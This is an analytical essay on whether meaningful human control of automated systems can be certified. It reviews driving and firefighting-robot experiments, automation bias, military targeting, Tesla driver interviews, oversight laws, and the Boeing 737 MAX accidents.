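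The supported prediction reveals a problem with using the questionnaire in an assessment. Drivers felt better understood when the wheel resisted them less, even though the car followed a prerecorded path, did not adapt to anybody, and so never understood their intentions. The researchers suggest that careful tuning may be enough to give drivers a sense of mutual understanding. If so, a manufacturer could raise its score for compatible representations by reducing the wheel's resistance, without giving the car any representation of its driver.

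Drivers also rated their responsibility fairly high in both modes. The researchers had told them beforehand that they remained responsible, and this seems to have been enough for them to accept responsibility, even though the system's limitations may have made it harder for them to act on it.

### Slow drivers who feel in control

The researchers offer two explanations for why drivers who reacted later felt more in control. The first is that drivers who feel in control become complacent and so react late. The researchers doubt this, because shared steering produced both faster reactions and higher ratings for control. However, their regression already adjusts for steering mode, which weakens this objection. Complacency could slow drivers within each mode even if shared steering, which keeps their hands busy, speeds everyone up. The second explanation is that a late reaction requires a larger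 correction, and making a larger correction leaves drivers feeling more in control.

Suppose the link is real. In an invented example, one driver notices the car drifting after half a second, nudges the wheel and rates her control 6 out of 10. Another notices after a second and a half, steers back sharply and rates hers 8. A certifier who relied on the questionnaire alone would prefer the second drive, although it left less room for error.

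Reaction time alone can also mislead, because it records the first detectable push on the wheel, even if that push is in the wrong direction. A driver may push back because the wheel moved in her hands, before she has seen the motorcyclist. Her reaction would be fast, but it would not show that she understood what the car had missed.

The two measures agreed about which steering system was better, although the researchers treat the difference in ratings as exploratory. A certifier might therefore get the same ranking of two designs from either measure, but she would get conflicting answers about in which trials the driver was in control.

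The researchers call their results preliminary evidence for a method. They write that perceived control doesn't show that the conditions for meaningful human control hold, since drivers can feel in control even when their ability or authority is limited. They still suggest that manufacturers could include such experiments in the safety cases they submit for type approval. A rating could support an assurance case's claim about how drivers experience the car, but the case would need something more to show that drivers have meaningful control.

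### Taking decisions back from a robot

*Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2025) looked more closely at how supervisors use an override. Its 72 participants worked with simulated firefighting robots in a burning office building, where the team had to make decisions such as whether to send firefighters in to rescue a critically injured person. The robot scored the moral sensitivity of each decision from 0 to 6. It passed decisions that scored above a threshold to the participant and made the rest itself. Participants could press a button to take back any decision.

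Each participant worked with two robots, for up to 15 minutes per robot. One robot handed its supervisor any decision that scored above 3.5, while the other, more autonomous robot handed over only those above 5.0. The scores came from formulas that the researchers had fitted to survey answers from 54 people, using features that expert firefighters considered important. In that survey, people's comfort with letting a machine decide turned negative at a score of about 4.2. By this standard, the more autonomous robot should also have handed over decisions that scored between 4.2 and 5.0.

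Participants took back only 27% of those decisions on average. An inspector who tested the button would have found that it worked, and participants had the authority to press it whenever they liked. The rate varied widely between participants, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points.

The 27% is how often participants stepped in where a typical person would have been uneasy about leaving the decision to a machine. It is not quite an error-detection rate, because the threshold of 4.2 reflects how comfortable other people felt. Participants could see the robot's score for each decision, and if someone sees a score of 4.4 but leaves the decision to the robot because she has good reason to trust it, she has arguably exercised control. In interviews with 22 of the participants, those who had left decisions with the robots mostly said they did so because the robots seemed competent, predictable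 and ethical.

The more cautious robot gave people 71% of the decisions and the other gave them 19%, but only 38 of the 72 participants noticed a difference between the robots. The other 34 worked with both within about an hour and did not realize that one was making most of the decisions. They can hardly have had an accurate picture of who was doing what, which the property of compatible representations requires.

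An assessor who looked only at the rescue results would have missed this and judged both teams successful. Most participants rescued every victim, and the robot's autonomy had no detectable effect on the proportion rescued.

### A score for control

Verhagen and colleagues also gave each participant a score for meaningful human control, based on the cascade model that Calvert and his co-authors developed for tracing. They measured five components, converted each to a scale from 0 to 1 and took the lowest:

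$$C = \min(a, b, c, d, e).$$

Here $a$ is how well participants felt they could exert control, $b$ is their awareness of the situation, $c$ is their understanding of the robot, $d$ is how often they intervened appropriately, and $e$ is their sense of moral responsibility. Quizzes during the task measured awareness and understanding, software logs measured interventions, and questionnaires measured felt control and moral responsibility.

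The average score was 51% with the cautious robot and 47% with the more autonomous one, a small but statistically significant difference. Understanding of the robot was most often the lowest component, in 39% of cases. Intervention was the lowest in 1% of cases with the cautious robot and 19% with the more autonomous one, while the participants' sense of exerting control was the lowest in 26% and 12% of cases, respectively. Giving people more decisions seems to have dealt with the weakness in intervention but made a weak sense of control more common, perhaps because they had more to do under time pressure.

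The researchers also varied what the robots explained. Some participants saw only the situation, the options and the sensitivity score. Others also saw which features had contributed to the score, or the possible good and bad consequences of each option. Participants who saw the consequences took back more decisions, particularly the more sensitive ones from the more autonomous robot, but their scores for control were not detectably higher. The minimum rule helps explain this, because a participant whose lowest component is her understanding of the robot cannot raise her score by intervening well more often.

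However, the component scores are not really comparable. Averaging 3 on a five-point questionnaire earns a 0.5, and so does answering half the quiz questions correctly. Harder quiz questions about the robot would have made understanding the lowest component more often and reduced overall scores, without any change in how people supervised. This is a bigger problem for setting a pass mark than for comparing two robots with the same quiz.

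In *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2024), five experts on meaningful human control discussed how to measure it. All five rejected a minimum score for tracing and preferred to aim for the highest score possible. They also wanted to see the components separately, since a single number doesn't show which one needs work.

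The group discussed how to classify a supervisor's responses when the robot keeps a decision. If the robot should have handed it over, taking it back is a hit and leaving it is a miss. If the robot was right to keep it, taking it back is a false alarm. The hit rate is

$$h = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}},$$

which makes the 27% in the later experiment a hit rate. Two of the experts thought that hits and misses mattered for control and that false alarms hardly did. This is reasonable if a needless intervention costs a firefighter a few seconds. It is less reasonable for hiring software, where an officer who overturns a sound ranking may cost a good applicant the job.

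The experts also wanted to know why a supervisor had missed something. All of them regarded misses caused by overload as a sign that control was lacking. One said there would be no meaningful human control if the supervisor had no means of finding out that a decision was sensitive, and another wondered whether responsibility should then pass to the designer. A hit rate of 27% does not show whether a supervisor was overloaded, uninformed or content with the robot's choice.

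### Triage with less to worry about

Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) measured three things separately: whether people felt in control, whether the team's decisions followed official guidelines, and whether those decisions matched the person's own moral values. They asked 21 people without medical training to play a doctor during a pandemic and allocate 16 fictitious patients to three intensive-care beds, six ward beds or treatment at home. The participants did this first alone, and then with software in three arrangements.

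- The software gave information and advice, and the participant decided.
- The participant and the software divided the patients between them.
- The software decided about every patient, following instructions from the participant.

In the first two arrangements, participants felt more engaged, could exercise more control and followed the guidelines more closely. When the software decided about everyone, they reported a lower moral load, meaning they put less effort into applying moral principles. Some had described the triage decisions as oppressive, so this may have been a relief. A certifier should therefore be wary of surveys showing that supervisors are happy with their role, since they may like it partly because they no longer make the hard decisions.

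Van den Bosch and colleagues consider compliance with guidelines a weak measure of control, because a system might follow them by coincidence. Agreement with the participant's values has a similar weakness. The researchers asked each participant beforehand whether factors such as age or profession should affect who gets a bed, then programmed the answers into the software for the second and third arrangements. The software's decisions could match a participant's values even if she did nothing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could accept this as control exercised in advance, provided she understood what the software would do with her answers, but an agreement score doesn't show whether she understood.

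### Automation bias and vigilance

There are two well-known reasons why a supervisor might miss an error even when she has everything she needs to catch it. The first is automation bias, which experimenters can measure by comparing people who do a task with an automated aid to people who do it without one.

In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to monitor gauges in a simulated flight task. Some had an aid that was usually right, and they knew that the gauges were completely reliable. On a few occasions the aid failed to point out an event. Students with the aid responded to 59% of these events, while students without it responded to 97% of the same events. On other occasions the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, and the students followed it about two-thirds of the time.

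Psychologists call these errors of omission and errors of commission. An officer who supervises hiring software commits an error of omission if she never opens a qualified applicant's file because the software did not flag it. She commits an error of commission if she reads the file, sees that the applicant is qualified and rejects him anyway because the software ranked him last. A log would show her agreeing with the software in both cases. The employer could reduce errors of omission by requiring her to read some files before she sees their scores. This would do less to reduce errors of commission if she still defers to the software once she sees the score.

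The decline of vigilance is a different effect, because it occurs when people watch for a rare event for too long, even if they have no advice to rely on. Norman Mackworth studied it in Britain in the 1940s, after radar operators had been missing signals from submarines. He had people watch a clock hand that moved in small regular steps and occasionally made a double step. They missed more of the double steps after the first half-hour than during it.

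Declining vigilance and automation bias call for different remedies. Shorter shifts and regular breaks are sensible responses to declining vigilance, but a well-rested officer may still trust the software over her own judgment. Training that shows her the software's mistakes may reduce that trust without keeping her alert through a long, quiet shift. A checklist item such as "operators have received training on automation bias" therefore covers at most one of these problems.

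The driving researchers cite earlier findings that drivers who switch from steering to monitoring become less vigilant and react more slowly. Their own experiment couldn't measure such a decline over a long drive, because every trial lasted less than two minutes.

### Whether a supervisor improves the result

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred experiments in which people and AI worked together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It did worse in tasks that involved making decisions but better in tasks that involved creating something. Performance also tended to fall where the AI outperformed the people and to improve where it did not.

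Wilson and colleagues infer that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. This doesn't follow from the review, because the standard of comparison rises along with the model. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time. With a model that is right 60% of the time, the two together reach 75%, a gain of five points over the better partner. With an improved model that is right 90% of the time, they reach 85%, a loss of five points. The outcome is still ten points better than before. (The figures are invented, but they fit the pattern in the review.)

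The review does undermine the assumption that a supervisor makes an accurate system more accurate. Take a yes-or-no decision where the software is wrong with probability $e$. The supervisor overrides a share $h$ of the wrong answers and a share $f$ of the right ones. She improves accuracy only if she corrects more answers than she spoils:

$$e\,h > (1-e)\,f.$$

If the software is wrong 5% of the time and a supervisor catches 70% of its errors, she can overturn at most about 3.7% of its correct answers without making the system worse. If a new version is wrong only 1% of the time and she still catches 70% of its errors, the limit falls to about 0.7%. She would then have to overturn correct answers about one-fifth as often, with fewer errors to learn from. This is another reason to think that false alarms matter.

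These experiments do not directly test control. A supervisor can lower a system's average accuracy and still be in control of it, and a hospital might accept some loss of accuracy if doctors could then take responsibility for each decision. But the hospital would have to justify the supervisor's role on those grounds, and it would need evidence to claim that she also makes the system safer.

Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing" to mean language about human involvement that puts a system in the best possible light. They recommend asking what effect the person has and what work supports that claim. An experimenter can test for an effect by running the same cases with and without the supervisor, as long as enough of the cases contain errors. If the decisions are the same, the supervisor has no effect on them.

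### Rare failures and ordinary jobs

Each of the eight automated trials in the driving experiment contained a failure, so the drivers met one about every 103 seconds. A car that needs help once per thousand hours fails about 35,000 times less often. At that rate, researchers would need about 100,000 hours of driving to observe a hundred failures. Experimenters therefore make failures more frequent, but this changes what they are trying to measure, because people notice failures more reliably when they expect them. Triggering a single unannounced handover per driver after months of ordinary use is more realistic but yields only one observation per person.

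The researchers had also told the drivers that the automation might cause collisions and that they would have to intervene when it behaved unsafely. The drivers then met a motorcyclist within two minutes, whereas a buyer who gets a similar warning in the manual usually doesn't have to act on it so soon. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* acknowledges that such a short experiment cannot capture how drivers adapt over days, or how their adaptations might combine with changes to the automation to produce unforeseen behaviour.

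Experiments also usually leave out the employer. Participants in the firefighting experiment could take back as many decisions as they liked without a manager asking why the work was taking so long. The supermarket's personnel officer may feel less free to do so. A researcher could give participants a heavy workload, and perhaps a bonus for speed, but it's much harder to simulate the worry that working slowly will hurt their chances of promotion.

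Most of these differences make supervision easier in the laboratory than at work. Volunteers are fresh, know that somebody is watching and have only one task. But some differences can make people supervise worse in the laboratory. Simulator crashes kill nobody, so participants may take risks they would avoid on a real road. Many participants are also beginners. Those in the firefighting experiment came from the researchers' university and personal contacts, and had one tutorial beforehand. A professional fire officer might take back far more than 27% of the decisions, or might trust the robot more after a year of successful rescues.

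A certifier should therefore usually give more weight to a failure than to a success. If rested volunteers who expect errors still miss most of them, the manufacturer needs a specific reason, such as better training, to claim that its customers' staff will do better. If the volunteers catch nearly all the errors, the certifier knows that people can do the task under good conditions, which is roughly all that Article 14 requires.

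Experiments are more dependable for component properties that don't change much with boredom, workload or pressure from managers. Researchers can test whether drivers hear an alert over road noise, whether a driver with weak hands can apply enough force to override the steering, and how long a driver who has noticed a problem needs to steady the car. Such tests go beyond verifying a component and validate it. Researchers can also test whether a display gives operators the information they need. If the makers of the firefighting robot added a counter showing who had made each decision, they could repeat the experiment and see how many people noticed the difference between the two robots. The counter should fail if half of them still didn't notice, even if every number on it was correct.

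## Studies of organizations and practices

Other researchers have studied human control in practice by interviewing military planners and car owners, cataloguing weapons, and reading government policies. Many of their findings support an achievement view, which holds that people and organizations achieve control, or fail to, while using a system. On this view, a working override and a trained driver make control possible, but someone still has to exercise it.

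### A pilot who never sees the target

Ekelhof (2019), in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, complains that nobody knows what meaningful human control means in practice, and examines how armed forces choose and attack targets. For her research, she interviewed or talked with more than 50 practitioners, attended courses on targeting, and observed military exercises and war games. She describes a routine mission in *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the law blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

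An F-16 pilot has to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already vetted the target. The pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, the expected harm to civilians, the recommended weapons, the aim points and the weather forecast. He flies to the area from which the bomb can reach the compound, and the computer suggests when to release it. He presses a switch, and the bomb steers itself to the coordinates by satellite. He probably never sees the compound, and he never gathers intelligence about it or analyses the law.

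An assessor who looked only at the cockpit would find something close to Article 36's example of a person who presses a fire button when a light comes on. Ekelhof thinks one could argue either way about whether the pilot exercises meaningful control, but she suggests that this may be the wrong question and would ask instead how the military organization ensures control over critical targeting decisions. Many people share that control, and they make some of the most important decisions before anyone chooses a weapon. An assessor could therefore examine the aircraft, the bomb and the pilot without learning who decided that the compound was a lawful target.

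Ekelhof's account shows where people make decisions, but not that those decisions amount to control. The planners who had the Chinese embassy in Belgrade bombed also had a review process, and none of them knew what they were about to hit. When many people share a decision, each can assume that somebody else has checked. The F-16 pilot relies on his superiors, the aircraft's computer and the bomb's guidance system. Tracing requires one person in the chain to have both technical and moral understanding, which a division of labour doesn't guarantee. Practitioners, courses and exercises are also better sources on how targeting is supposed to work than on how it works under pressure in wartime.

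She also criticizes the diplomatic debate for focusing on the operator and the moment of use. This criticism may fit the diplomats better than the people who introduced the concept. In an essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, someone who wrote early briefing papers on the term recalls that the original arguments by Richard Moyes of Article 36 did not require physical control over a weapon. The essayist understands human control as "the set of structures humans create to manage the conduct of war".

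### How practice lowers the standard

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, studied air defence systems, which at least 89 militaries use to track incoming aircraft and missiles and shoot them down. They catalogued the automated features of 28 systems and looked closely at how people worked with four that had brought down airliners or friendly military aircraft.

Bode and Watts found that as militaries delegated more tasks to machines, operators moved from active control to passive supervision, which left them with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". Bode and Watts call the resulting control meaningless in two senses. Operators can't deliberate, because the systems are too fast and the tasks too complex, and each new delegation has narrowed the meaning of "control". Militaries responded to the problems with some changes in tactics, but did not fundamentally reconsider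 whether to keep adding automation.

According to Bode and Watts, decades of this practice have produced an unspoken norm that a reduced role for operators is appropriate. An invented example shows how this could happen without anyone deciding it. Suppose reviewers approve a new model of a weapon if it cuts the operator's time to decide by no more than a fifth compared with the previous model. The original model gives her 60 seconds. Five models later, all of them approved, she has

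$$60 \times 0.8^5 \approx 20 \text{ seconds}.$$

No reviewer agreed to cut her time by two-thirds. The risk is greatest where a rule uses a word like "appropriate", as the US directive on autonomous weapons does. An assessor who reads "appropriate" as "similar to what good militaries do now" will lower the standard whenever those militaries lower theirs.

The norm is difficult to prove. Policymakers don't state it, so Bode and Watts infer it from how the systems developed, but faster missiles could explain some of the same developments. A navy might accept passive supervision because no sailor can react in time, and still consider it a bad arrangement. Bode and Watts also picked the four systems because of their failures, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often operators lose control. In a later report, *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, they ask the same question about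 weapons that circle over an area before they attack.

Bode and Watts disagree with Ekelhof about where to look for control. They hold that interaction between the operator and the machine at the point of use is decisive, more so than control exercised earlier, for example during development. They want international law to require that operators understand the situation and how the system makes targeting decisions, including its known weaknesses, and that they can scrutinize the machine's choices and abort an attack. Training is necessary for this, but they warn that it is not a complete solution.

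Both accounts may be right about the weapons they describe. A compound stays where it is, so planners can establish most of the relevant facts days before the attack. An air defence crew has to identify an aircraft when it appears on the screen, which headquarters cannot do in advance. An assessor should therefore find out when the morally relevant facts become available and whether the people on duty then can use them.

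### What Tesla drivers reported

Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, studied how far everyday driving meets the tracking and tracing conditions. They analyzed 99 of 103 interviews, excluding four in German. The participants had Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta, a test version that also drove on city streets, and both systems required constant supervision. The interviewers found participants through Tesla groups on social media and through referrals. The interviews lasted 78 minutes on average, and the interviewers did not introduce the concept of meaningful human control.

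To evaluate tracking, they searched the transcripts for passages about four safety features. They then judged whether each feature had behaved as Tesla describes it and whether the driver felt safe and trusted it.

| Feature | Where it met expectations | Where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Blind-spot monitoring | Showed drivers nearby cars before a lane change | Sunlight blinded a camera |
| Lane departure avoidance | Kept the lane on long motorway trips | Came too close to parked cars |
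| Emergency braking | Stopped for a car the driver had not noticed | Braked when nothing was there |
| Collision warning | Warned of a car veering into the driver's lane | Sounded at every reboot of a faulty display |

Blind-spot monitoring and lane departure avoidance matched both Tesla's description and the driver's expectations in more than 80% of the passages about them. Accounts of emergency braking and collision warnings were much more mixed. One driver's car stayed in a lane that became a turning lane and drove straight through it. The researchers note that the feature still functioned as intended, since it kept the car in its lane, but they classify the case as a departure from Tesla's description. The car would have passed a bench test of lane keeping, but such a test would not check whether it drove the trip correctly.

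An earlier analysis of the same interviews, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, compared what drivers wanted the car to do with how they felt about it. Added up over accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping in lane, its counts of passages are:

| | Car did what the driver wanted | Car did not |
|---|---|---|
| Driver felt safe | 41 | 13 |
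| Driver felt unsafe | 0 | 37 |

In about a quarter of the passages where drivers felt safe, the car had not tracked their reasons. Some of these drivers felt safe because they could easily take over, including one who nearly always kept a foot on the accelerator to override sudden braking. Another was content because the car seemed to be the better driver. An assessor should treat these explanations very differently, because the driver with a foot on the pedal is keeping control, while the other may be giving it up. The zero in the table should also be read with some caution, since the researchers often had to infer what a driver had wanted from the same remark in which the driver complained of feeling unsafe.

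The 2025 study uses perceived safety and trust to measure whether a feature meets the driver's expectations, which makes it less able to find cases like the 13 in the table. If a driver feels safe because she trusts the car's judgement over her own, the study counts her expectations as met, even though the car may not be responding to what she wants.

To assess tracing, Suryana and colleagues treated the driver as the accountable person because Tesla's guidelines do. Their criteria, drawn from those guidelines, were that the driver stays alert, keeps her hands on the wheel, can correct the car and accepts responsibility. They found that drivers followed the safety instructions inconsistently, and that tracing also varied with drivers' confidence and with which of the two systems they were using. One driver trusted the car to keep its lane and so paid less attention to its position.

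These criteria are less demanding than the original theory. A driver can keep both hands on the wheel without knowing that the car may overlook a piece of wood on the motorway. The study also included no interviews with Tesla's engineers or managers, so it can't show whether one of them understood the car and accepted responsibility for it. The participants belonged to Tesla groups or knew someone who did, and Tesla had selected them for the test version partly by their safety scores. They probably knew more about their cars than most buyers, so other drivers may well lapse at least as often and may not share their good habits.

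In his dissertation, which includes both studies, Suryana concludes that meaningful human control is "an empirically observable property of ongoing human–automation interaction". This version of the achievement view is fairly encouraging for certifiers, since an inspector can examine something observable. A less encouraging proposition, which he offered for debate, is that the only way to keep operators feeling responsible is to make sure they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous, but the Tesla drivers liked lane keeping because it let them stop thinking about the lane.

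### Rules that require a person

Governments usually respond to worries about automated decisions by requiring a human in the process. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some require that officials be free to depart from its advice, and some require that human input be meaningful. Green compared these requirements with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies require. He thinks the policies make matters worse by giving a false sense of security. Wilson and colleagues quote his charge that the policies create "a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms" and avoid accountability, while the official who was supposed to catch the error may be blamed.

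The two parts of Green's argument need different evidence. Experiments on automation bias support his doubts about people's ability to oversee algorithms. But he also claims that oversight rules make it easier for agencies to adopt bad algorithms, and the text of 41 policies can't show what an agency would have done without them. An official who wants an algorithm might have bought it anyway. The claim is still plausible, because if an agency can satisfy a rule by assigning a clerk, complying costs much less than fixing the software.

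In their critique of "humanwashing", Wilson and colleagues point to a similar incentive in European data protection law. Some protections apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so a company may escape them by adding a person. The British regulator insists that the person's input be meaningful, but Wilson and colleagues complain that papers, suppliers and deployed systems rarely make clear how to achieve this.

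Wilson and colleagues also object to the phrase "human in the loop". In a robot's control loop, sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions to the motors. An operator who is part of that loop sees what her instructions did and can correct them. Wilson and colleagues argue that decision systems provide no such feedback. When the supermarket's personnel officer rejects an applicant whom the software ranked last, she usually doesn't find out whether he would have been good at the job, so she can't learn from her mistakes. This seems too strong as a general claim, since an employer could hire some low-ranked applicants and tell her how they did. But an assessor should check that someone has arranged such feedback before accepting the word "loop".

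Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price take the argument further in *Humans in the Loop*, a 2023 law review article. They describe a trap named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers notice that an algorithm is bad at something, such as handling exceptions, and add a person because people are good at it. They then assume that the combination will have the strengths of both. The article argues that adding a person isn't enough, because the combination has problems of its own, and that the law should regulate the human-machine system as a whole.

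They also distinguish the roles a person may have, which include correcting errors, giving the people affected the dignity of a human decision, slowing the process down, or just being someone who can be held accountable. These roles can conflict. If the personnel officer is there to correct the software, her employer might reasonably have her read only the doubtful cases. If she is there because applicants deserve a person's consideration, she has to read every file, including those where she will change nothing. An assessor can't decide whether her workload is acceptable without knowing which role her employer wants her to fill.

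### The achievement argument

None of these authors argues that certifying control is impossible, but their work suggests an argument for that conclusion:

1. Meaningful human control consists in what people and organizations do while they use a system.
2. Verifying components before use shows only what the machine and the people are able to do.
3. People who are able to do something may not do it.
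4. So verifying components before use cannot establish meaningful human control.

The third premise is hard to deny after the firefighting experiment, where people could take sensitive decisions back from the robot but mostly didn't.

The first premise is too strong. A lifeguard who only watches on a quiet afternoon is still in charge of the pool, because she would act if somebody got into trouble. Tracking is counterfactual in the same way, so control consists partly in what people would do. But to remain ready to act, the lifeguard has to stay awake, stay fit and face the water. The premise is more plausible if it says only that control depends on things people must keep doing.

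With that change, the argument still shows that checks on components before use can't settle whether people will be in control later. The checks do provide some evidence, because what people can do is evidence of what they will do. The argument also allows a certificate of control that expires, though not a permanent one, since people have to keep exercising control. Restaurant kitchens are certified in a similar way. Cooks have to clean them every day, so inspectors grade them and come back to see whether they are still clean.

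How soon it should expire depends on how quickly control lapses. Suppose lapses occur at random at a rate of $\lambda$ per year, and an inspector comes every $T$ years, notices any lapse and has it corrected at once. The average share of the time during which the certificate is false is then

$$1 - \frac{1 - e^{-\lambda T}}{\lambda T}.$$

If a good arrangement lasts two years on average (an invented figure), $\lambda$ is 0.5. With an inspection every three years, the certificate is false 48% of the time. Yearly inspections reduce this to 21%, and quarterly ones to 6%. Real inspections would do worse, since inspectors miss things and managers tidy up before inspections. Nobody seems to have measured $\lambda$ for overseers of hiring software, but a field study could.

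Periodic inspection also doesn't address the problem Bode and Watts describe. If the inspector's idea of adequate control changes with common practice, she can return every month and still approve a slow decline. The standard has to stay fixed between visits, for example as a minimum number of seconds for an operator to decide.

### Certifying the organization

An organization can check itself every week, which is too often for outside inspectors to visit. This is a good reason to certify organizations as well as products, as aviation has long done. An airline needs an air operator certificate as well as regulator-approved aircraft. To get the certificate, it must show the regulator that it has an adequate organization, supervises its flights, trains its crews and maintains its aircraft. It keeps the certificate only while it continues to do so under the regulator's supervision. Airlines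 also run safety management systems, which are procedures for finding hazards, deciding what to do about them and checking whether the remedy worked.

For AI, the nearest equivalent is ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organization. It requires a policy, assigned responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and continual improvement. Certificates typically last three years, with yearly visits. They cover how an organization manages AI and do not establish that people control any particular system. The supermarket could hold one even if its officer had 900 applications to review on a Monday, provided it had assessed the risk and planned to address it.

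Armed forces could certify a crew together with its machine, a possibility that has come up in NATO's discussions of human-machine teams. Armies already qualify tank crews by having them fire at targets together on a range. This suits an emergent property because the examiner watches the crew and machine work together. But the result applies only to that crew with that machine, so if the gunner leaves or the software changes, someone has to decide whether they still count as the team that was certified.

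An organization also needs outsiders who can make it answer for what it does. In 2021, Ilse Verdiesen, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Virginia Dignum proposed a framework for autonomous weapons that combines control at the levels of the technology, the people working with it, and governance. Governance matters in Ekelhof's F-16 case because the planners, the lawyers and the pilot all belong to one chain of command, and a parliament or a court could ask questions that a subordinate might not. Whoever answers for the process would have to set it up and then check from time to time that it still worked.

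### Does auditing an organization repeat the problem?

An auditor who certifies the supermarket might confirm that it has a procedure for reporting excessive workloads, that the personnel officer has signed it and that a committee reviews the reports. These are properties of the organization's parts, like a working alert or steering wheel in a car. But the officer may never use the procedure because her manager dislikes complaints. The auditor would again have inferred control from a list of working parts. A second auditor who checked the first one's procedures would face the same problem.

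Aviation regulators avoid this regress by watching people work. Pilots regularly fly emergencies in a simulator while an examiner observes, and inspectors sit in the cockpit on ordinary flights. Examiners have seen crews handle an engine failure, so the regulator doesn't have to infer from the training manual that they can. An audit of AI oversight could include similar observation, but the evidence would be weaker. Hiring software, for example, has no agreed equivalent of an engine failure to test, and a wrongly rejected applicant is harder to notice than a plane crash.

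Auditors can also ask whether a procedure has ever worked. At the supermarket, the auditor could ask for the most recent report of an excessive workload and what happened next. If the manager sent a second officer the following Monday, the procedure has worked at least once. If two years have passed without a report, either the workload was always reasonable or nobody dared to complain. The auditor can compare the number of applications with the officer's hours to see which is more likely.

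## Accident investigations of approved systems

Accident investigators can obtain flight recorders, onboard video and company files, so they often learn everything that happened on a particular day, which auditors rarely do. Their reports on three systems developed by American companies describe people who had a working override and a duty to use it, but were not in control when they needed to be.

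The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX. Tesla itself certified its cars equipped with Autopilot, since US carmakers declare their own compliance with federal safety standards. Nobody certified Uber's test car in Tempe, Arizona, so that case can show whether a supervisor's presence is enough, but not whether a certification scheme works.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, and in some conditions they tend to push the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS to counteract this. If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

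On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Ejere, killing 157. On both flights the sensor on the captain's side gave a false high reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which took part in both investigations, examined how Boeing had assessed MCAS. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) relies on preliminary reports for the accidents themselves, but it describes the assessment in detail. The pilots had these means of control:

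- switches on each control wheel that could stop or reverse the movement of the stabilizer at any time;
- two cutout switches that disconnected the automatic commands from the stabilizer's motor;
- a procedure for a runaway stabilizer, which told them to use the cutout switches and then trim the aircraft by hand.

On the Lion Air flight, MCAS moved the stabilizer more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered it each time with the switches on the control wheels, though they did not fully counter the last few movements. This is strong evidence that those switches worked. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had encountered the same fault, used the cutout switches, and landed safely.

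Boeing wrongly assumed that pilots would readily recognize an unintended movement of the stabilizer, act immediately to relieve the force on the controls, and follow the procedure they had memorized, all without exceptional skill or strength. It therefore classified the hazard as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". This classification determined how strict the requirements for the equipment, procedures and training had to be, so the optimistic assumption about pilots lowered the standard the equipment had to meet. Boeing then had to verify that each supporting system met the requirements for a "major" hazard, which it could have done perfectly without discovering that the classification was wrong.

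Boeing tested pilots in a simulator, but it moved the stabilizer directly instead of simulating a faulty sensor. The pilots felt the controls get heavier and saw the nose drop. A faulty sensor also sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides disagree. Dana Schulze, the NTSB's director of aviation safety, told reporters, "That's the actual scenario that never got evaluated in the simulator," according to the Daily Herald. The crews of the three flights each responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed.

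This was a poor check, and Boeing could have run a better one before certification by making the sensor fail and letting the alerts sound. The testers were not necessarily at fault, because FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to make these assumptions and did not clearly tell them to consider several alerts at once. A realistic test could also have missed the problem if Boeing had tried it on only a few crews. If one crew in five would lose the aircraft (an invented figure), three crews would all succeed about half the time, since $0.8^3 \approx 0.51$. Boeing would have needed 14 crews to bring the chance of seeing no failure below 5%.

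Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered a flight manual revision that described the symptoms of a faulty sensor and instructed pilots to set the stabilizer trim switches to cutout and leave them there for the rest of the flight. An assessor who checked the manual on the morning of the Ethiopian Airlines crash, four months later, would have found the right instruction in it. The crew of that flight discussed the switches, and the flight data suggest that they used them. But the aircraft was already badly out of trim, and they had to keep pulling on the controls to stay level. The data suggest that about half a minute before impact the switches were no longer at cutout, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

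The properties of the parts did not guarantee the conditions that make up human control. The switches worked and the pilots were licensed, but the pilots and aircraft together could not recognize this fault and correct it in time.

### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Tesla certifies its cars to federal safety standards that do not test whether drivers supervise Autopilot constantly, as it requires. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), can later audit a manufacturer's certification or investigate a suspected defect. NHTSA began such an audit for Tesla's new robotaxi with *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

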